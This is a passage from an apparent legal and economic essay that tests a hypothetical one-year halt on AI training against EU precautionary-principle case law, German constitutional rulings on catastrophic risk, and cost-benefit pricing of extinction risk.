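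EU judges in effect give the regulator the deference that Borowski tries to express as a number. Alexy's formula reduces the weight of the case for a measure when the evidence behind it is uncertain. Under the manifest-error standard, EU courts make no such reduction when a firm cannot show that the regulator's assessment is implausible. Uncertain evidence therefore weakens the case for a precautionary measure much less in the EU courts than in Alexy's formula.

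### Two judgments on the same day

On 17 May 2018 the General Court dismissed Bayer's and Syngenta's challenges to the neonicotinoid restrictions. On the same day, in a case brought by BASF, it annulled most of the restrictions that the Commission had imposed in August 2013 on fipronil, an insecticide from another chemical family. Those restrictions were also meant to protect bees.

According to the General Court of the European Union's press release on both cases, *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions* (2018), the Commission breached the precautionary principle by restricting fipronil without first comparing the consequences of acting with those of not acting. The court annulled the restrictions for this reason. A ban on seeds treated with fipronil survived only because BASF did not sell such seeds and had no right to challenge it.

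The Commission had little more evidence to offer in the neonicotinoids case. Its main evidence was an internal note of 21 January 2013 to the responsible Commissioner. An annex reported the main results of the Humboldt study, including its conclusions on how a ban would affect the economy, jobs and the environment. It also mentioned that a study for the European Parliament recommended a total ban and that environmental groups wanted the same. In the note, officials admitted that they had no complete overview of the alternative products.

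This was enough for the General Court of the European Union. The Commission only had to acquaint itself with the positive and negative effects of acting and of not acting, and take them into account. It did not have to produce a formal report, because the 2000 guidelines do not prescribe a format. The judges thought precise calculations would usually be impossible, since a regulator that knew all the consequences would not need the precautionary principle.

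The judges were also easily satisfied about the costs. Germany, France, Italy and Slovenia had suspended certain uses for several years without reporting any loss of productivity. Syngenta objected that the Commission had never investigated, and that "if one does not look one will not find". But these governments had attended several meetings where they could have raised problems, and the court allowed the Commission to rely on their silence. The court added that member states could authorise banned products for up to 120 days where farmers had no alternative.

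A short annex to an internal note thus seems to largely explain why one restriction was valid and another void. The duty can still help, because an official who has to read about the costs may soften or drop a measure. But if a summary of the industry's own study is enough, the duty does little to ensure that the benefits exceed the costs. The Commission has since set itself a stricter standard in its 2017 internal guidance, which, as Bozzini and Stokes point out, calls for a proportionate impact assessment for every decision that invokes the precautionary principle.

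BASF's victory would make no noticeable difference to growers, according to Agri-Pulse's *European court backs neonicotinoid restrictions*, because the company had already decided not to renew fipronil's registration as a seed treatment.

Bayer appealed, but Syngenta did not. In 2021 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dismissed the appeal. It rejected all of Bayer's arguments, including that the duty to assess consequences became meaningless if four bullet points about an industry study could satisfy it. The judges corrected the General Court on one point, in the Commission's favour, holding that the Commission may review a pesticide's approval at any time, even without new scientific knowledge. They also held that nobody can demand an exhaustive risk assessment where the precautionary principle applies. Once the Commission has produced solid evidence for its doubts, the manufacturer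 has to show that the substance meets the criteria. The Commission had already tightened the restrictions on Bayer's two substances in 2018, twelve days after winning in the General Court.

### The example rule before an EU court

Suppose that EU law allowed the Commission to impose the example rule and that an AI company sued. The company's best argument would probably be that human extinction through AI is mere conjecture, and it could cite Marcus's doubts. The Commission would need to answer with an expert evaluation that starts from evidence, such as dangerous behaviour in tests of existing systems, and reasons from there to the greater danger. Pointing to the size of the harm would not be enough. In the bee case the Commission reasoned from treated seeds to sprayed leaves. Reasoning from a failed safety test to extinction is a much larger step, and the halt would be most vulnerable there.

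If the court upheld the evaluation, disagreement among experts would not help the company much, because the judges would not choose between Hubinger's alarm and LeCun's lack of concern. The Commission could decide that a 1% chance of extinction is more than society should accept.

The company might then argue that the halt fails the Commission's own guidelines, under which a measure must make it possible to achieve the chosen level of protection. The halt only lowers the danger from 1.0% to 0.9%, and if 1.0% is unacceptable, 0.9% presumably is too. The Commission would have to present the halt as one step among several, and the year of testing as preparation for the others. A court that asks only whether a measure is manifestly inappropriate would probably accept this.

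The Commission would also have to show that it had considered the costs, including any benefits that the halt delays, and compared them with the consequences of letting training continue. It would not have to show that reducing the risk by one chance in a thousand is worth $850 to each person. A halt backed by a reasoned assessment would probably stand, even on evidence too weak to justify it under the three-step weight formula. If the Commission made no such assessment, the halt could be annulled, as the fipronil restrictions were. The court gave the missing assessment as its reason for annulling those restrictions, and it made no exception for especially grave dangers.

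Two features of the case law make this prediction less certain. First, the judges have accepted substantial losses for "certain traders", but the example rule costs everybody money, and a court might examine a burden on the whole population more closely. Second, the "manifestly inappropriate" test in the bee case is part of agricultural law. However, the judges gave the Commission wide discretion because it had to make complex technical assessments, and that reason applies at least as well to AI.

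Delay could matter more than any of these arguments. Bayer and Syngenta sued in August 2013 and received their judgment almost five years later. Unless a judge suspended it at the start, a one-year halt would end long before such a judgment, and the company would mainly be fighting for compensation. If the judges suspended or annulled the halt early because the assessment was missing, the Commission could write one and try again, but training would continue in the meantime.

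A smaller dispute of this kind is already possible. Since August 2026, the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has allowed the Commission to restrict market access for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. A company could challenge such a decision in the General Court. The power covers access to the EU market, not training, so the Commission could not use it to impose the example rule.

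The Commission has been less demanding when it relaxes protection. In November 2025 it proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, with a staff working document instead of a full impact assessment. The postponement, which became law in July 2026, covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Separate duties in the Act address the large-scale risks of the most powerful general-purpose models, so an assessment of the delay would have had little reason to consider catastrophic risk.

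Campaigners can sometimes challenge a decision in court for protecting too little. In *Pollinis France v Commission* (General Court of the European Union, 2025), a French association contested the Commission's refusal to reconsider a longer approval period for the fungicide boscalid. PAN Europe's *EU highest Court declares toxic insecticide cypermethrin illegally re-approved* describes a similar case, in which the campaign group asked the Commission to withdraw its renewed approval of an insecticide that is highly toxic to bees, and the court annulled the Commission's refusal. Both groups used a procedure that lets associations request an internal review of decisions under environmental law. Someone who believes the Commission should have halted AI training would find it much harder to get a court to hear the case.

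## German constitutional law on catastrophic and irreversible harm

In Germany, a person who thinks the state is doing too little about a danger can file a complaint with the Federal Constitutional Court. Article 2(2) of the Basic Law, the German constitution, guarantees the right to life and physical integrity, and the court has long derived two obligations from it. The state may not injure or kill people without justification, and it must guard them against dangers that others create, which is known as the duty to protect.

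### Too much and too little

When an AI company challenges a halt on training, judges can ask whether a milder measure would suffice and whether the burden is disproportionate to the benefit. They have no specific measure to test this way if a citizen complains that there is no halt, because the state could have responded with licences, inspections, liability rules, a halt or a treaty, and the constitution does not require any particular one.

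In the *Headnotes to the Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021), which concerns climate policy, the Federal Constitutional Court explained that rights against state interference prohibit particular conduct, whereas duties of protection are "essentially unspecified". The legislature therefore decides how to meet a danger. The court finds a breach of these duties only if the state has taken no precautions, if its precautions are manifestly unsuitable or completely inadequate, or if they fall significantly short of the goal.

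This leaves the legislature a wide range of choices between doing too much and doing too little. Similarly, Borowski would uphold either a strict or a lax limit on nitrogen oxide. A citizen can't necessarily demand a halt, even if a court would uphold one against a company's complaint.

### The Kalkar reactor

The leading case on dangerous technology is the Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). The authorities had issued a first construction permit for a fast breeder, a nuclear reactor that produces more fuel than it uses. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. A higher court in North Rhine-Westphalia thought parliament should have written more specific rules for a technology involving so much plutonium, and referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

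The Atomic Energy Act required an operator seeking a licence to take every necessary precaution in the light of "existing scientific knowledge and technology". The farmer could fairly call this vague, but the judges thought the vagueness made people safer. Under a statute that refers to generally recognised technical rules, officials need only find out what most practitioners think, and practitioners may lag behind the research. Fixed limits would have kept the level of safety the same, whereas a statute that refers to current science becomes stricter as the science advances, without an amendment.

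The judges also held that the acceptable probability of an accident must be as low as possible, and lower still as the possible harm becomes more serious. German safety law generally follows this pattern. Marburger (1981) explains that lawyers define a danger by the probability and extent of the damage together, so even a remote possibility of damage can count as a danger in exceptional cases.

Neither the statute nor the judges gave numbers. If the tolerable probability fell in exact proportion as the number of deaths rose, a state that accepted a 1-in-10,000 chance of an accident killing 100 people would accept only a 1-in-800-billion chance of one killing eight billion. Probability thus has a separate role here, which it lacks in Alexy's weight formula.

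Even so, the court accepted a residual risk of harm and used what it called practical reason to decide where that risk begins. Once a danger is practically excluded according to the available science, the remaining uncertainty comes from the limits of human knowledge, and all citizens must bear it.

The court upheld the Act and left the decision about breeder reactors to the politicians. Only the future would show whether the technology was useful or harmful, and the judges said they had no legal criteria for predicting this. But they held that where reasonable doubts are possible, every branch of the state has a continuing duty to try to recognise dangers in time, and parliament may have to reconsider its decision if circumstances change.

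One of the judges' reasons does not apply well to AI. They accepted that parliament had not yet examined the consequences of using breeder reactors on a large scale, because Kalkar was only a prototype and the decision on large-scale use would not come before the 1990s. This reasoning depends on people being able to build a prototype, learn from it and still decide against large-scale use. Those who fear extinction from AI think that a single experimental system could cause it.

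According to *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte*, a history of the project, the builders finished the reactor in 1985 but never obtained an operating licence, because the party governing North Rhine-Westphalia wanted to abandon nuclear power. The project ended in March 1991.

### The fear that a collider would destroy the Earth

In 2008 a German woman living in Zurich went to court over the Large Hadron Collider, a machine near Geneva that collides protons at almost the speed of light. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, was about to start it up. She feared that the collisions would create miniature black holes, which might grow and destroy the planet within five years. CERN has immunity from national courts, so she asked for an order requiring Germany, one of CERN's 20 member states, to press for limiting the collider's energy to a level that older machines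 had already reached safely.

Most physicists saw no danger, for several independent reasons. The collisions might not have enough energy to create black holes. According to Stephen Hawking's theory, any that did appear would evaporate immediately. Even if Hawking was wrong, cosmic rays had caused similar collisions in the atmosphere throughout Earth's history without harm. And if miniature black holes could destroy celestial bodies, certain dense stars could not exist.

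The woman lost in two administrative courts and then took her case to the Federal Constitutional Court (2010). On 18 February 2010 a chamber of three judges refused to admit her complaint, but they set out a demanding standard for dangers of this size.

Under the sliding scale from *Kalkar*, the greater the potential harm to life or health, the lower the probability at which the state must provide effective protection. If many people could suffer serious harm, an early sign that events are moving in that direction is enough to trigger this duty. If a scientific project could cause damage of "apocalyptic" extent, that outcome must be practically excluded according to the state of science and technology.

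The judges also said that the state must take suitable precautions if the possibility of catastrophe is comprehensible and scientists are either discussing it or at least cannot rule it out completely. If the state itself takes part in the dangerous activity, it must stop.

Like the *Rio Declaration*, this standard pulls against Alexy's second law of balancing, which demands more certainty for heavier burdens.

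### Why the complaint failed

The judges did not reach this standard because they thought the woman had not shown that a danger existed. Even the few scientists who thought a disaster possible said only that nobody had refuted their theoretical models, which depended on many uncertain premises. Most scientists rejected those premises. The woman added ideas of her own, including an "atto-quasar", that nobody had published or even worked out in outline.

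She argued that the state had to refute the warnings by experiment before the collider could run at full energy. The judges answered that demanding a refutation does not substantiate a warning. Otherwise, an opponent could stop any research project by inventing a disaster to fit it. They also refused to let the size of the harm make up for the missing argument. The dispute was about whether the danger existed at all, whereas in *Kalkar* everybody agreed that radioactivity kills and disagreed about whether engineers could control it.

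This demand guards against invented catastrophes, as Alexy's second law does. It is also modest, at least on paper. The complainant must give a coherent causal account that others can check and that takes the counterarguments seriously, but she does not have to prove that the disaster is likely.

The judges also gave the government broad deference. The government must use the available sources of knowledge, consider every defensible scientific view and carry out an expert risk analysis. If it does, the courts will not replace its assessment with their own, because they cannot settle a scientific controversy. The German government considered the danger ruled out, and the judges held that the administrative courts had been entitled to accept that.

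Irreversibility did help the complainant on one procedural point. She had gone only through the emergency proceedings, and the government could have told her to wait for a full judgment. But the collider would probably have reached the energy she feared before then. If she was right, her rights would have been lost for good, so the judges did not make her wait. A German court could in principle hear a complaint about AI much sooner than the EU judges heard Bayer's.

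The standard's legal weight is uncertain. An order refusing to admit a complaint does not bind other courts as a judgment by one of the court's two eight-member Senates does. The chamber refused the complaint partly because it considered the law already settled by the nuclear decisions, which left the case without fundamental significance. But the passage it cited from *Kalkar* concerned dangers that the legislature knew to be real, so applying it to a disputed danger extends it somewhat. The outcome also did not depend on the sentence about apocalyptic harm, and a later Senate could narrow it without much difficulty.

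### The climate order of 2021

The climate order has far more authority, because all eight judges of the First Senate decided it after a full examination. People in Germany, Bangladesh and Nepal, some of them children, had challenged the Federal Climate Change Act of 2019. The Act required Germany to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to at least 55% below 1990 levels by 2030. Its aim, following the Paris Agreement, was to keep warming well below 2°C and preferably to 1.5°C. The complainants wanted a firm limit of 1.5°C.

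The complainants' argument from the duty to protect failed. The judges agreed that the duty covers climate change and can extend to future generations, especially where irreversible processes are at stake. But they found no breach, because the science was uncertain and Germany could reduce the damage to health by adapting its cities and flood defences. Relying on adaptation alone would have been completely inadequate, but the judges did not find Germany's actual policy to be so. One study predicted that Germany's measures would cut emissions by only 51%, but this did not breach the duty either, since the government still had time to correct the shortfall.

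The complainants in Germany succeeded with a different argument, about their future freedom. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere, so a temperature limit implies a fixed budget of emissions. The government's environmental advisers had calculated that from 2020 Germany could emit another 6.7 billion tonnes and have a 67% chance of doing its share to keep warming to 1.75°C. The Act allowed slightly more than six billion tonnes by 2030. The remainder would hardly last another year, and the state would then have to restrict nearly everything that still caused emissions.

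The judges therefore treated the generous allowances as close to an interference with the freedom of people who would live under the later restrictions. The complaint that the state was doing too little thus became a complaint that it would burden people too much, so the stricter test of proportionality applied. One generation may not use up most of the budget while bearing little of the burden itself and leave the next to make an "emergency stop".

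Because the used part of the budget could not be restored, the Federal Constitutional Court required a justification immediately, not only when the restrictions arrived. Irreversibility also affected the court's weighing. Article 20a of the Basic Law obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life. The court did not give this obligation absolute priority, but it held that the obligation gains weight as climate change intensifies and that exceeding the critical temperature could be justified only under strict conditions. This approach is more useful for irreversible harm than a score that is already at its maximum, because the weight can still increase as the danger gets closer.

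The legislature must take account of even mere indications that serious or irreversible damage is possible, provided they are sufficiently reliable. But the court did not treat the figure of 6.7 billion tonnes as an exact limit, because the true budget could be larger or smaller.

The court gave parliament until 31 December 2022 to set out how emissions reductions would continue after 2030, and the existing rules stayed in force in the meantime. It did not tell parliament how much to cut. Parliament could also choose the method, as long as people and companies knew early enough what reductions to expect.

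The government also could not justify inaction by pointing out that Germany causes only about 2% of the world's emissions. A state that cannot solve a global problem alone must seek international cooperation and still do its own part. AI developers can move abroad more easily than a country's traffic and heating can, so a national halt to AI development might achieve less than a national climate law. Under the court's reasoning, however, a state still could not refuse to act solely because it cannot solve the problem alone.

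### Linde's proposal for Canada

Canadian judges face a similar problem in two cases, *La Rose v Canada* and *Mathur v Ontario*. Young claimants argue that weak climate policies violate their right to life, liberty and security under section 7 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. One question is whether the harm to them is "grossly disproportionate" to what the government gains. This seems to require a figure for how much Canada should cut, but the Paris Agreement does not give one. To reach a figure, somebody has to choose a temperature limit, convert it into a carbon budget, spread the budget over time and divide it among countries. The claimants in *Mathur* tried to avoid these choices by arguing that Ontario's target was too weak under any of them.

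Linde (2025), in *Assessing Gross Disproportionality in Climate Change Litigation*, proposes that courts stop looking for an absolute limit. A judge would first work out how much warming the government's policy is consistent with and how badly that warming would affect the claimants, then compare this harm with the cost of cutting emissions further. If the harm was grossly disproportionate to that cost, the government could still try to justify it under section 1 of the Charter, which permits reasonable limits on rights.

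Linde would give governments broad deference on contested science and political priorities. Once claimants have produced detailed calculations supported by experts, however, a government would keep that deference only if it answered them and disclosed its own assumptions, methods and choices. According to Linde, neither Canada nor Ontario has explained what level of warming its policy implies. This standard is stricter than the one the EU judges applied to the Commission, from which they accepted an annex to an internal note.

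The proposal's weakness is that if judges defer on both the science and the priorities, a government with a well-written explanation may win nearly every time, especially when the harm must be *grossly* disproportionate. But an explanation that includes numbers also gives voters and other experts something to criticise, and a comparison seems easier to defend than a limit that judges have to choose themselves.

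### Is a 0.9% chance of extinction "practically excluded"?

Suppose that Germany adopts the example rule, a citizen complains that it is too weak, and the court accepts a 1% chance of extinction as scientifically arguable. The one-year halt only reduces that risk to 0.9%, and neither level of risk is practically excluded. Read literally, the collider standard therefore requires much more than the halt.

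The judges never gave a number, so it is hard to say how much more. If each further year of testing removed a tenth of the remaining risk, the halt would have to last 44 years to bring the risk below one in 10,000, and 88 years to bring it below one in a million. The standard would then be almost an absolute prohibition. The cost of $850 per person per year would not matter, and neither would the value of the lives at stake, which some participants in the collider debate tried to express in money.

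Under the three-step weight formula, a permanent ban based on plausible evidence scored 1/2 and was disproportionate. Yet the collider standard could oblige parliament to pass the same ban on the same evidence. Parliament would then lose in court either way, to AI companies if it passed the ban or to the citizen if it did not.

There are two ways to avoid this result. One is to rely on the distinction between the state's own activities and those of others. The judges in the collider case required the state to stop only where it takes part itself. For dangers that private companies create, they asked for "suitable precautions", and a year of testing could qualify. A government that trained or financed the largest models would find it harder to use this argument. This reading fits the wording, but it is in tension with the sentence that an apocalyptic outcome must be practically excluded.

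The other is deference, but the outcome depends on who arrived at the 1%. If the government had consulted experts on all sides and concluded, like LeCun, that there was nothing to fear, the Federal Constitutional Court would probably accept this, as it did with the collider. If the government's own analysis gave 1%, deference would help the citizen, because the judges would have no reason to replace that figure with a lower one and the government would have to explain why it tolerated the risk. Unfortunately, this rewards a government for not producing an estimate, although its duty to carry out a proper risk analysis limits how far it can avoid examining the risk.

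The citizen would also have a stronger case than the woman from Zurich, because most physicists considered her scenario refuted, while the survey Sandle reported suggests that no comparable majority has ruled out catastrophe from AI. As in an EU court, the hardest part would be showing that failed safety tests point to extinction. Marcus's doubts about extinction resemble the judges' objections to the collider warnings. A claim about losing control of AI would be easier to support.

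Even if the complaint overcame these obstacles, the court would be unlikely to order a ban. If parliament had done nothing about an officially recognised 1% risk, the judges could find a breach fairly easily, because a complete lack of precautions is one of the recognised grounds. With the halt in place, they would more probably tell parliament to decide what happens after it ends, as they did in the 2021 climate case. Parliament had 21 months in that case. If the court set the same deadline on the day the halt began, training could resume nine months before the plan was due.

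The judges could also use Linde's approach and ask the government to justify the remaining 0.9%. The government would then have to say what reducing the risk further would cost and why it was not worth it.

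## How cost-benefit analysis prices the risk of extinction

An economist could use the value of a statistical life to tell that government what a further cut in the risk is worth in dollars. This value is the price of a small risk of death, scaled up to one whole death. When Sunstein wrote, the US Environmental Protection Agency used about $6.1 million, based mostly on studies of wages and consumer products. American agencies now routinely use $10 million or more, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025).

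### The price of the example rule

The one-year halt cuts each person's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points, or one chance in a thousand. At $10 million a life, that is worth

1/1,000 × $10,000,000 = $10,000 a person.

The halt costs $850 a person, so it passes easily, with benefits almost 12 times its costs.

Since nobody knows how much a year of testing would achieve, it helps to run the sum backwards. The break-even risk reduction is the smallest cut in the risk at which the halt pays for itself:

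$850 ÷ $10,000,000 = 0.000085, or 0.0085 percentage points.

That is less than a hundredth of the original danger. Testing would have to expose only about one in 118 of the systems that would otherwise prove lethal, whereas the example assumes one in ten. The halt would also pass the cost-benefit test if a life were priced much lower, at any value above $850,000.

If testing always removes a tenth of the danger, the value of the halt is proportional to the danger, which is not true of a score in Alexy's weight formula.

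| Chance of extinction without the halt | Cut in percentage points | Worth to each person |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | $100,000 |
| 1% | 0.1 | $10,000 |
| 0.085% | 0.0085 | $850 |
| 0.01% | 0.001 | $100 |

Hubinger's estimate was higher than the figure in the top row. The bottom row matches AI models' median estimate in September of the chance of a catastrophe within twelve months, although their definition included disasters that kill only a tenth of humanity. Someone who puts the danger at one in a thousand, far below Hubinger's estimate, should still support the halt, but someone who agrees with LeCun should not.

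### Large risks and certain death

The standard price is derived from small risks. The halt changes the risk by ten times as much as a job with a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, which is a fairly modest extrapolation. Larger changes are a problem because people cannot pay more than they have. At the standard price, removing a 10% risk of extinction would be worth $1 million per person, or about 12 years of GDP, and removing a certainty of extinction would be worth $10 million per person, or about 118 years of GDP. As the risk grows, the amount people would actually pay must fall further below these sums.

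Economists can also ask how much money people would want in exchange for accepting a risk. In theory, if the risk is small, this amount is close to what they would pay to avoid it. But a person facing certain death might pay everything she owns to avoid it, while no sum would make her accept it, because she could not spend the money.

The choice between these questions depends on whether AI companies are entitled to train their models or the public is entitled to safety, which a cost-benefit analysis does not settle. In the first case, the public has to pay for its safety and can pay no more than it has. In the second, the companies have to buy the public's consent, which they cannot do if the risk is high enough. The choice hardly matters for a measure that lowers the risk by one chance in a thousand, but it would matter a great deal for a project with a one-in-two chance of killing everyone.

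Wage studies are also limited because a worker who accepts a dangerous job expects his children and his country to survive him. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) suggests that people may accept a higher risk of their own death than humanity should accept of extinction, because survivors can have children and replace those who die. If so, $10 million a life is too low a price for deaths in an extinction.

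### Posner and Johnson on particle colliders

Richard Posner thought the price should be much lower when the risk is tiny. In 2004 he examined the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider on Long Island, an older machine than the one near Geneva. Some people feared that it could produce a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, recasts his analysis as an equation. Posner counted benefits of $2.1 billion over ten years and costs of $1.7 billion. He put the chance of extinction at 1 in 10 million a year, or one in a million over the decade, and the loss at $500 trillion:

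$2.1 billion − $1.7 billion − ($500 trillion ÷ 1,000,000) = −$0.1 billion.

On these numbers, the experiment was not worth running. Posner reached the $500 trillion by valuing each life at only $50,000, multiplying by six billion people, doubling the result to allow for future lives, and discounting it. He knew that wage studies implied a value of around $5 million a life, but he thought that the compensation people demand is not proportional to the risk. They might want an infinite sum to face a one-in-two chance of death and nothing to face a minuscule one.

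Johnson, a law professor, answers that "dead is dead". A person who eats a contaminated peach is just as dead whether the odds were one in three or one in a billion. If people neglect small risks, that is a mistake in their reasoning, and economists use cost-benefit analysis partly to avoid such mistakes. He therefore goes back to the ordinary price:

$5 million × 6 billion people = $30 quadrillion.

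A one-in-a-million chance of losing $30 quadrillion is an expected loss of $30 billion, or 75 times the $0.4 billion that Posner otherwise expected to gain from the collider. The collider would be worth running only if the chance of disaster over the decade were below 1 in 75 million.

Johnson is right about small risks. When a payment is too small to change how much a dollar matters to someone, halving the risk should halve the payment, so the price per life stays the same. A regulator who used $10 million for road deaths and $50,000 for collider deaths would, in effect, treat one road death as equal to 200 collider deaths. Posner's point about the one-in-two chance is much better, because there the payment is out of proportion to the risk because money is useless to the dead, not because anyone has made a mistake.

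Posner did not use the low price consistently either. The magazine Reason reported a talk in which he priced a bioterrorist attack that kills 100 million Americans. He used $7 million per life and added $300 trillion for pain and suffering, for a total of $1 quadrillion. The government was spending $2 billion a year on research to prevent such an attack. Posner calculated that this spending made sense only if the yearly probability of an attack was 1 in 500,000, and he believed the real probability was much higher. Under his theory, that belief could justify a somewhat higher price per life, but it does not adequately explain a price 140 times as high.

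Johnson also shows how easily Posner's verdict changes. Posner had plucked the collider's benefits "out of the air", so Johnson raises them to $3.0 billion, lowers the price of a life to $35,000 and gets a gain of $1.1 billion. Johnson's figure of $180 trillion for the cost of extinction seems to leave out Posner's doubling for future lives. Including the doubling would raise that cost to about $350 trillion and reduce the gain to about $0.95 billion, which would still support Johnson's objection.

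The results become stranger still if the loss is infinite. A probability of zero then gives an expected loss of zero, while a probability of one in a trillion gives an infinite loss. Physicists who say that there is no significant risk could mean either. (A related problem arises with fat-tailed risks, in which enormous losses remain likely enough to dominate the average.)

Johnson concludes that cost-benefit analysis is of little help in judging risks of ending the world. For the collider this is fair, because nobody had a well-founded probability and the expected gain was close to zero. The result for the example rule is less sensitive to the assumptions. The rule passes by a wide margin at any of the prices per life that American agencies use, as long as its effect on the risk is close to the assumed one. At Posner's $50,000 a life, it would be worth only $50 a person and would fail, but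 he meant that price for risks far smaller than one in a thousand.

### Why prices for several catastrophes do not add up

AI is one of several dangers that a government might spend a share of GDP to reduce. The government could do the same calculation for engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and approve every measure that passes. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck show in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that this can be a mistake even if each calculation is correct.

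In their main model, a catastrophe permanently reduces consumption, and a society can prevent it by giving up a fixed share of its consumption forever. Suppose people would sacrifice 50% of their consumption to prevent either one of two such catastrophes, and preventing each costs 37.5%. Each project then passes a cost-benefit test on its own. But adding the two values gives 100%, and nobody would give up all consumption to protect it.

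In the model, preventing both is worth 67%, under a common assumption about how quickly extra consumption loses its value (a risk aversion of 2). It costs 61%, because the second project takes 37.5% of what is left after the first. Preventing both is better than preventing neither, but preventing only one is better still, because paying for the first project leaves people poorer and each further sacrifice hurts more.

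The problem is minor when the costs are small, because a halt that costs 1% of GDP for one year leaves nearly all of GDP for other purposes. The problem becomes serious for programmes that cost a tenth of GDP or more, and some calculations for AI involve costs that large.

### Losses in the distant future

To compare a future loss with a present cost, economists discount it. They divide it by 1 plus the discount rate, once for every year of delay. For a loss of $1 trillion in 200 years,

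$1 trillion ÷ 1.03²⁰⁰ ≈ $2.7 billion at a rate of 3%, and

$1 trillion ÷ 1.01²⁰⁰ ≈ $137 billion at 1%.

A difference of two percentage points in the discount rate changes the present value of the loss fiftyfold. At 7%, the same loss is worth about $1.3 million today.

Discounting future losses makes sense when the loss is money. If the government invests $2.7 billion at 3% a year and leaves it to grow, a future government will have $1 trillion in 200 years to pay for the damage. This argument fails for extinction, because no one would be left to compensate. Other reasons for discounting still apply: people are impatient, later generations will probably be richer, and something else might destroy humanity first. Only the last gives a clear reason to count a later death for less than an earlier one.

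The value that cost-benefit analysis assigns to people not yet born depends almost entirely on the discount rate. At 3%, a life worth $10 million counts for about $27,000 if it ends in 200 years and about $4 if it ends in 500. In his article, Johnson values a year of life at $129,000 and supposes that six billion people could live on Earth for another five billion years, until the expanding Sun makes it uninhabitable. Without discounting, extinction would then cost $3.87 septillion ($3.87 × 10²⁴). An endless stream of equal yearly amounts is worth one year's amount divided by the discount rate, so at 3% his figure shrinks to about $26 quadrillion, slightly less than the $30 quadrillion he got for the people already alive.

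Longtermist philosophers object to this because they think the main reason to prevent extinction is the enormous number of people who could still be born. A government can spend a lot on prevention without settling that dispute. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that standard cost-benefit analysis can justify large sums even if it gives no weight to future generations. The example rule fits their view, since all $10,000 of its benefit goes to people alive during the halt.

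### How much to spend on AI safety

Jones, an economist at Stanford, also starts with people alive today. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%. He concedes that this may not have been the right amount. But if AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, the comparison suggests that a large effort to reduce that risk might be worthwhile.

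He assumes that AI will be developed in any case and carries a single risk of extinction at the end of a period of some years. His formula for the best share of GDP to spend on reducing it, *s*, is

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones expresses the value of life in years of consumption. If a life is valued at $10 million and annual consumption is $56,000 per person, a life is worth about 180 years of consumption. With a 1% risk and an effectiveness of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so the best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk is about 1.8%.

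In his full model, the effectiveness of spending depends on how much people have already spent. The baseline assumes that the danger is ten years away, that people give no weight to future generations, and that spending can remove at most half of the risk. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The optimal share falls to 8.3% if the starting risk is only 0.5%. Adding one future generation as large as the present one to the baseline raises it to 29.5%.

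Jones then ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from plausible ranges. The average share was 8.1% of GDP, and in about 65% of the runs it was at least 1%. In 33.1%, however, the best amount was nothing at all. According to Jones, spending nothing is best when

effectiveness × years × willingness to pay < 1.

Effectiveness now means the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate (0.5). Willingness to pay is the value of eliminating all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP (0.6). In the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. It falls below 1 if the risk of extinction is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if spending is a fifth as effective.

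But the 15.8% is hard to reconcile with Jones's own prices. Spending that share of GDP each year for ten years adds up to about 1.6 years of GDP. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which at his prices is worth about 0.4 years of GDP. Even removing all of the removable risk would be worth only 0.6 years. The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model uses ten years of spending to calculate how far the risk falls, but only one year to calculate what people give up. If both calculations cover ten years, the number of years drops out of the test above and the product becomes 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. At the baseline values, the best amount to spend would then be zero.

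These figures come from the March 2025 conference version. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the scenarios he considered.

Safety work could still be worth the money, because the baseline uses very pessimistic assumptions about how much spending reduces the risk. In the baseline, spending the first 1% of GDP for one year lowers the risk by about 0.0035 percentage points, less than half of the 0.0085 that the halt needs to break even. The example rule assumes a cut of 0.1 points for the same money, nearly 30 times as much. On Jones's curve, the first billion dollars also has hardly more effect than the next. If some safety measures are cheap and others are expensive, a modest programme could easily pass a cost-benefit test that one on the scale of 15.8% of GDP fails. The case for spending therefore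 depends mainly on how effective it is, and there is very little evidence about that.

### How much risk to accept for faster growth

A halt may also delay benefits. In an earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones asked what risk of human extinction would be worth taking if AI raised economic growth to 10% a year. He found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality.

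Suppose that people have 40 years left to live, and that AI will either kill them immediately or extend that to 80. If they care only about their expected years of life, they should accept any risk of death up to 50%. The declining value of money as people get richer doesn't change this result, because they are trading years of life for years of life.

The same reasoning could defeat the example rule. The halt saves an average of one life per thousand people. In a country where nine people per thousand die each year, a one-year delay to medical advances that would prevent one in nine of those deaths would result in just as many deaths as the halt prevents. The $850 figure does not account for deaths caused by such a delay.

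Growiec and Prettner compare a world without transformative AI, where the economy grows 1.75% a year, with one in which AI takes over the economy and either kills everyone immediately or brings rapid growth. In their baseline, growth with AI is 30% a year, the discount rate is 3% and risk aversion is 1.5. Under these assumptions, a planner acting for humanity would accept AI only if the chance of extinction was below 0.28%. She would therefore not build the technology at a risk of either 1.0% or 0.9%.

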